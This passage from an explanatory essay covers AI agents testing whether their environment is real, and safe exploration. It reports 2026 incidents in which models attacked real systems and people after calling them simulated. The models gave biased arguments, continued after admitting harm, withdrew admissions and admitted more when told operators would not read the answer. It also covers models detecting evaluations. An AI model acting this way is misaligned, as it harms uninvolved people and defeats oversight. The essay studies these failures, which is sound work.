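The research model used about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to test whether the internet it had reached was real. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was. Others seemed to suggest that it wasn't, such as the absence of a well-known public file store and some replies that came back faster than the model thought possible over a real connection.

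To measure bias, Anthropic showed the outputs each model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of that model. It then compared the copies' judgements with what the original model had written during the incident.

| Model | Outputs it read as signs of reality during the incident | Outputs that fresh copies read as signs of reality |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

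The research model classified another 38% of the outputs as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Mythos 5 described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. The research model's figures cover only the period when it was considering the question, which partly explains why it looks less biased than Mythos 5.

The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original models commented only when they chose to. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access, which gave the original models reason for some extra doubt. But reasonable initial doubt should decrease as contrary evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5's doubt didn't.

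Misreading results can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an agent starts at 50:50 and gets nine independent results. Six favour "real" by 2 to 1, and three favour "simulated" by 2 to 1. The correct odds are $2^6/2^3$, or 8 to 1 in favour of "real". If the agent explains away the six as things a good simulation would include, but counts the other three in full, it ends up with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of "simulated".

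When Anthropic replayed the research model's period of deliberation, the model again wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays. When someone pointed out the fault in follow-up questions, the model always conceded at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and decided that the environment was real.

One likely source of the bias is that the model needed a simulated target to finish its task. In replays where researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of reality, the model read the evidence correctly and left the real targets alone, but then always looked for other targets that might be simulated. When researchers gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. When they offered the same option after the model had deliberated, it ended the task within ten turns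 in 40% of replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar reasoning in a separate incident, in which AISI had deliberately given models internet access for a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it targeted a maintainer of unrelated software and described that person as simulated.

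One of its reasons was that the software's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which it inferred that the maintainer was an AI. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the comparison.

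### Failing to act on the answer

An agent can also reach the right answer, or come close to it, and proceed anyway. To look for this, Anthropic took transcripts of the incidents, changed the evidence shown to the model at a chosen moment, and let it continue from there many times.

In replays starting just before Mythos 5 committed to releasing the harmful software, adding signs of a real system raised the share in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without these signs, so the evidence changed what it wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. Other agents have similarly found planted solutions and not used them.

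Stronger statements did change Mythos 5's behavior. When an output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never released the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to release it. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder.

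For Opus 4.7, the edits confirmed that authorisation was the variable that mattered. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with it (69% before, 67% after). A notice forbidding access cut engagement to 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but this was partly luck. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might never have stopped. When researchers inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the target was real, it backed off every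 time.

These experiments have several weaknesses. The replays started partway through a transcript, so a model may have been continuing what it was already doing. In longer replays, another model invented the replies, and language models classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore puts more trust in differences between conditions than in any single rate. The edits can show which evidence changes a model's behaviour, but not what the model believed. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated. It treats this as weak evidence because its tools for reading that activity can produce false descriptions.

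Mythos 5's answers to direct questions are harder to dismiss. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers. By the time it released the software, it almost never did so, although it had found nothing to justify the change. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% versus 13%).

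When the agent admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged. Even then, an attack would be justified only if the harm to a real target were less than 100 times the benefit at 1%, or 50 times at 2%.

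Järviniemi and colleagues tested more directly how a model's actions differ from what it says. In long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's full record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from the AISI incident, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would be out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still continued in every simulated run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

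Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued after saying that doing so would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models. The researchers suggest that safety training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

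### Later models

Anthropic and AISI each simulated these situations and ran a range of models in them. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, including taking on a false identity, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver harmful software to an outside target.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of harmful software (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
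| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |

Anthropic's rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the program running the simulation actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than possible harm as its reason for holding back.

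In every harmful run in Anthropic's version, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake. That conclusion was justified if the simulation gave itself away. The later models reached it less often than Mythos 5 and were also less likely to do serious harm when they did. In replays of the original incidents, Mythos 5.1 chose the safer course fairly consistently. Opus 5 chose it in every replay of Mythos 5's key decision but in almost no replays of the research model's.

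Anthropic could not find a single cause of the bias. One possibility is that many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure where it is may learn to assume it is in one. Training on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earns reward only for accepting that it can't finish, reduced the bias. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had left an early set of these tasks out of the released model's training and now considers that a mistake.

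### Recognising a test

Another possible explanation for the newer models' improvement is that they realised they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs, while later Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

An agent can be in a test without being in a simulation. The models in the 2026 incidents were right that they were being tested, but the systems they attacked were real. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, but worse if it thinks nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and it still had the second-highest rate of attempted attacks.

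*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. Each model classified 746 records of AI conversations and tasks as coming from either evaluations or real use. The main score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

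A score of 0.89 is good, but an agent with that score still can't safely treat every suspected test as harmless. It might correctly flag 80% of tests and wrongly flag 20% of real conversations. If 1% of its conversations are tests, only about 4% of those it flags will be tests.

The scores are also an imperfect guide to what models do unprompted. Li and colleagues asked models about evaluation directly, which they think gives an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, provided that it answers honestly. The models were also partly detecting the style of whichever AI had written the replies. But models do raise the subject unprompted in some 2025 findings that Li and colleagues summarise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

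A model may also represent the difference internally without its output mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate evaluation prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were deployed still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being evaluated. Some doubt is reasonable, since a tester could write the same instructions. But if most of a model's conversations are real, 55% is far too high, and a model that treats tests as harmless would take risks with real people when it mistook real use for a test.

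Suspicion seems to be less common in simulated robot control. *SayDo* (2026) examined hazardous episodes in which a model controlled a robot step by step, and found signs of suspicion in 6% of those with visible reasoning. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images didn't look like photographs. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the danger may also have been easiest to see in the episodes that looked most like tests.

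Evaluators can make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments with real traffic and with traditional hand-written tests for GPT-5.2. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, while traditional tests produced much higher rates. As tests match real use more closely, the likelihood ratio between the two for anything the model sees gets closer to 1, so the model can gain less by trying to work out whether it is being tested.

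## When is probing dangerous, and how can the danger be limited?

Suppose a probe has a value of information of 5 units but also a chance $p$ of causing a disaster that costs 10,000. The probe is worthwhile only if

$$5 > 10{,}000\,p,$$

so the chance of disaster must be below 0.05%. Small risks also add up. At 0.05% each, 1,000 probes bring a 39% chance of at least one disaster.

The agent usually doesn't know $p$, the chance of disaster per trial. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.05%, it would need about 6,000 trials without a disaster. If $p$ were 0.05%, that many trials would produce three disasters on average. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. A near miss may be a warning, but the agent can't tell the probability from it.

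Caution doesn't always help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Most guarantees for learning algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Others apply only to how well the agent does from its current position, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success.

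### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this lenient standard is dangerous. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and scale values to the same range. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

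$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right]=0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is the history so far, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward the agent can expect, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. The agent may occasionally receive the maximum reward, but it never reaches a position where nearly all its future rewards are close to the maximum. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

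"Incapacitated" here means that, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, even with a small fixed probability. This would be no loss to a chess program, but an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every plan in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent follows a certain plan in such a situation four times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the true one until the fifth trial of the plan, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent never makes that fifth trial, so its observations fit both environments and it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it passes up a value of 1 whenever the situation recurs, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts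 the guarantee. The same argument applies to any finite number of trials.

If the plan has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent survives $N$ trials with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is 37% after 1,000 trials and 0.005% after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The paper gives the example of a child who wasn't asymptotically optimal because he never tested his idea that he might fly if he jumped from high enough.

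Nearly the same result holds for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average, including a form of posterior sampling for general environments.

The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to destroy itself, so its designers might switch it off long before then. It also doesn't cover agents with weaker guarantees, such as those that perform well only in a limited class of environments. Nor does it cover an agent that simply maximises expected reward under its prior. Such an agent may stop exploring because it expects another probe to lose more reward than it gains, like the agent with two levers and only eight pulls left. But it can still be unsafe, because with a poor prior it can destroy itself on a probe that it wrongly considers worth the risk.

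### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor, who can be a person or a program that the designers trust. Mentee keeps beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and calculates how much information it would gain by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, its chance of handing over eventually falls to zero. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

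In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The comparison was uneven because only Mentee had the mentor's help, but it shows that an agent can do well with little help.

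This remedy assumes that the mentor explores safely, and the agent gives up experiments that the mentor wouldn't make. The remedy also protects the agent only while it explores. When Mentee acts alone to earn reward, it can still misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself.

Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unfamiliar. They assume that the mentor's action in one state is nearly right in similar states, with an error at most proportional to the distance between the states. Before taking an action, the agent finds the most similar state in which the mentor chose it, and asks for help if that state is too different from the current one. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

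The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues proved in the earlier paper that without this condition, an agent must either ask the mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

Even with it, the agent may need an impractical amount of help. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

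where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Leaving aside constant factors, a million steps need about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The guarantee assumes the agent can see the full state and measure similarity perfectly, which is its most serious limitation for an agent facing hidden variables. If an icy road looks exactly like a dry one to the agent, it doesn't ask for help. The CoinRun agent that mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin had a similar problem.

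### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that protects itself by assuming the worst. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief, such as 95%. Calling this set $\mathcal M^\beta$, it follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu,$$

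which has the best worst-case value. Such an agent explores very little by itself, so it also hands over to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. It does this less and less often as it learns.

The agent's main protection is against events that have never happened before, such as a chemical leak. Alongside the true model μ, the agent has a model that is identical except that a leak reduces all later rewards to zero. Until a leak happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the pessimistic one less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any plan that causes a leak has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes the first leak is at most

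$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the true model's prior probability and $c$ is the pessimistic model's prior probability as a fraction of that. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.1, β must be 99.999% to keep the chance of a leak below 1%. A period of watching the mentor first can raise the true model's probability and make the bound less demanding.

The designers don't have to define a leak or even think of one. But the true environment must be among the agent's models, and the calculation is feasible only when those models are very simple.

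The agent also avoids unprecedented events that are harmless or useful. In the earlier two-lever example, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and there is a 10% chance that the other always gives 1. A pessimistic agent never pulls the uncertain lever, even with 1,000 pulls left, unless the mentor does so first. It can still improve on the mentor by learning from what the mentor's actions reveal. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent learns to favour the one that gives 1.

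### Keeping a way back

If the designers can say what counts as unsafe, such as hitting a wall, the agent doesn't have to avoid everything new. It can limit itself to probes it can return from, though it may have to learn which ones these are. Plaut and colleagues summarise a method, proposed by Grinsztajn and colleagues in 2021, in which the agent learns this from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, as an intact vase comes before a broken one, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second state to the first.

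*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a region known to be safe. The agent keeps every model of its dynamics that fits the data so far. It follows a plan only if the plan would obey the safety limits and end in the safe region under all of these models. Among such plans, it picks one that would reach a poorly understood state under at least one model. If the agent reaches that state, it collects data there. If it ends up somewhere else, it learns about its dynamics from how its path differed from that model's prediction. The agent must always be able to return to the safe region, but it doesn't have to return.

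In simulated drone flying and car racing, this agent lost about a tenth as much reward as either an agent that never learned or one that explored before starting the task.

The safety guarantee holds only if the noise and the irregularity of the dynamics stay within known limits, so a fault that broke those limits would void it. The agent also can't find safe behaviour that is cut off from what it already knows to be safe. Suppose a robot can stop before a ditch or clear it at full speed, but falls in at any speed in between. If it can only extend its range of safe speeds gradually, it will never learn that full speed is safe.

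Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy that is already safe, and a budget $d$ for the cost of unsafe behaviour. Before each new action, their method, SOOPER, checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate, including a penalty for uncertainty, of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If their total exceeds the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and we ignore discounting. An action with an estimated cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2 would bring the total to 11, so the agent avoids it. If more data later reduce the penalty to 0.5, the total falls to 9.5 and the agent can try the action.

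Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout. This is good evidence that an agent can probe safely on fast, noisy hardware. However, the method needs a safe policy to start from, a model with accurate uncertainty estimates, and a way to reset the car between episodes. The budget also limits only average harm, so it can allow rare disasters. For example, a 0.05% chance of 10,000 units of harm adds only 5 to the average, which could fit within a budget of 10.

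### Testing in a simulator first

An agent can make its most dangerous probes in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Designers often vary the simulator's friction, masses and other properties to prepare the agent for hidden differences, a method called domain randomisation. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that this doesn't guarantee safety. A policy that meets a cost limit on average across the simulators can exceed it on the real system, by an amount that depends on the policy and on how much the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones. If the limit is 10 and the mismatch could add 3, the designer has to require a simulated cost of at most 7, which may rule out policies that would have been safe in reality.

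A simulator also can't reveal a hidden variable that it leaves out. A robot won't find out about a loose wheel in a simulator whose wheels are always tight. Designers can use real data to correct the simulator, as ASID did with one episode of real movement, but collecting that data requires probing the real environment.

The agent can also run simulations while it works. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. This shield simulates several steps ahead to find a safe replacement that also suits the task. In grid tests, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best route. The safety guarantee holds only if the designers supply a safe fallback controller and a safety model that includes everything that could happen.

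All these uses of simulation require the agent to know which environment it is acting in. In the 2026 security incidents, models attacked real systems while calling them simulated.

### Probes that change what they measure

A probe can also change the variable it is meant to measure. Suppose a robot wants to know whether a cable is sound and tests it with a heavy load. A sound cable always holds, but the test weakens 5% of them. A weak cable holds 20% of the time. If the probability that the cable is sound was $x$ before the test, then after it holds the probability is

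$$x'=\frac{0.95\,x}{x+0.2(1-x)}.$$

If the cable has a 90% chance of being sound at the start, then after one successful test, the probability that it was sound before the test is 97.8%, but the probability that it is sound now is only 92.9%. This second probability never rises above 93.75%, however many tests the cable passes, because each test may have weakened it. An agent that ignores this possible damage will become far too confident that the cable is sound.

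Probes can change people too. A shop's pricing agent might raise prices to find out how loyal its customers are, and lose some of their loyalty by doing so. The customers also pay the higher prices, and the agent's reward may not include that cost. An agent that counts only its own gain will make a probe that gains it 5 even if someone else loses 10,000. An agent that covers a camera to study its reward signal may also deprive people of information they rely on.

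### When asking is better than testing

Suppose an action gains 5 if it is harmless and loses 10,000 if it is dangerous, and $p$ is now the probability that it is dangerous. The agent can ask a person first, at a cost of 1. The person always approves harmless actions but also mistakenly approves one dangerous action in 20. The expected rewards are

$$\text{try it: } 5-10{,}005\,p, \qquad \text{ask first: } 4-505\,p.$$

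The agent should try the action if the risk $p$ is below about 0.01%, ask first if it is between 0.01% and 0.8%, and avoid the action if it is higher. Asking is therefore the best choice over a wide range of risks, and an agent with only a rough idea of $p$ can still choose well.

Asking a mentor what they would do can be safer than asking them to approve an action. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor might never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger if the agent proposed it.

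Testing is better than asking a person when mistakes do little harm and nobody knows the answer. For example, a person probably can't say how many degrees a picture turns for each pixel the control moves. The agent can find out by moving the control 10 pixels, and can move it back if the picture turns too far.
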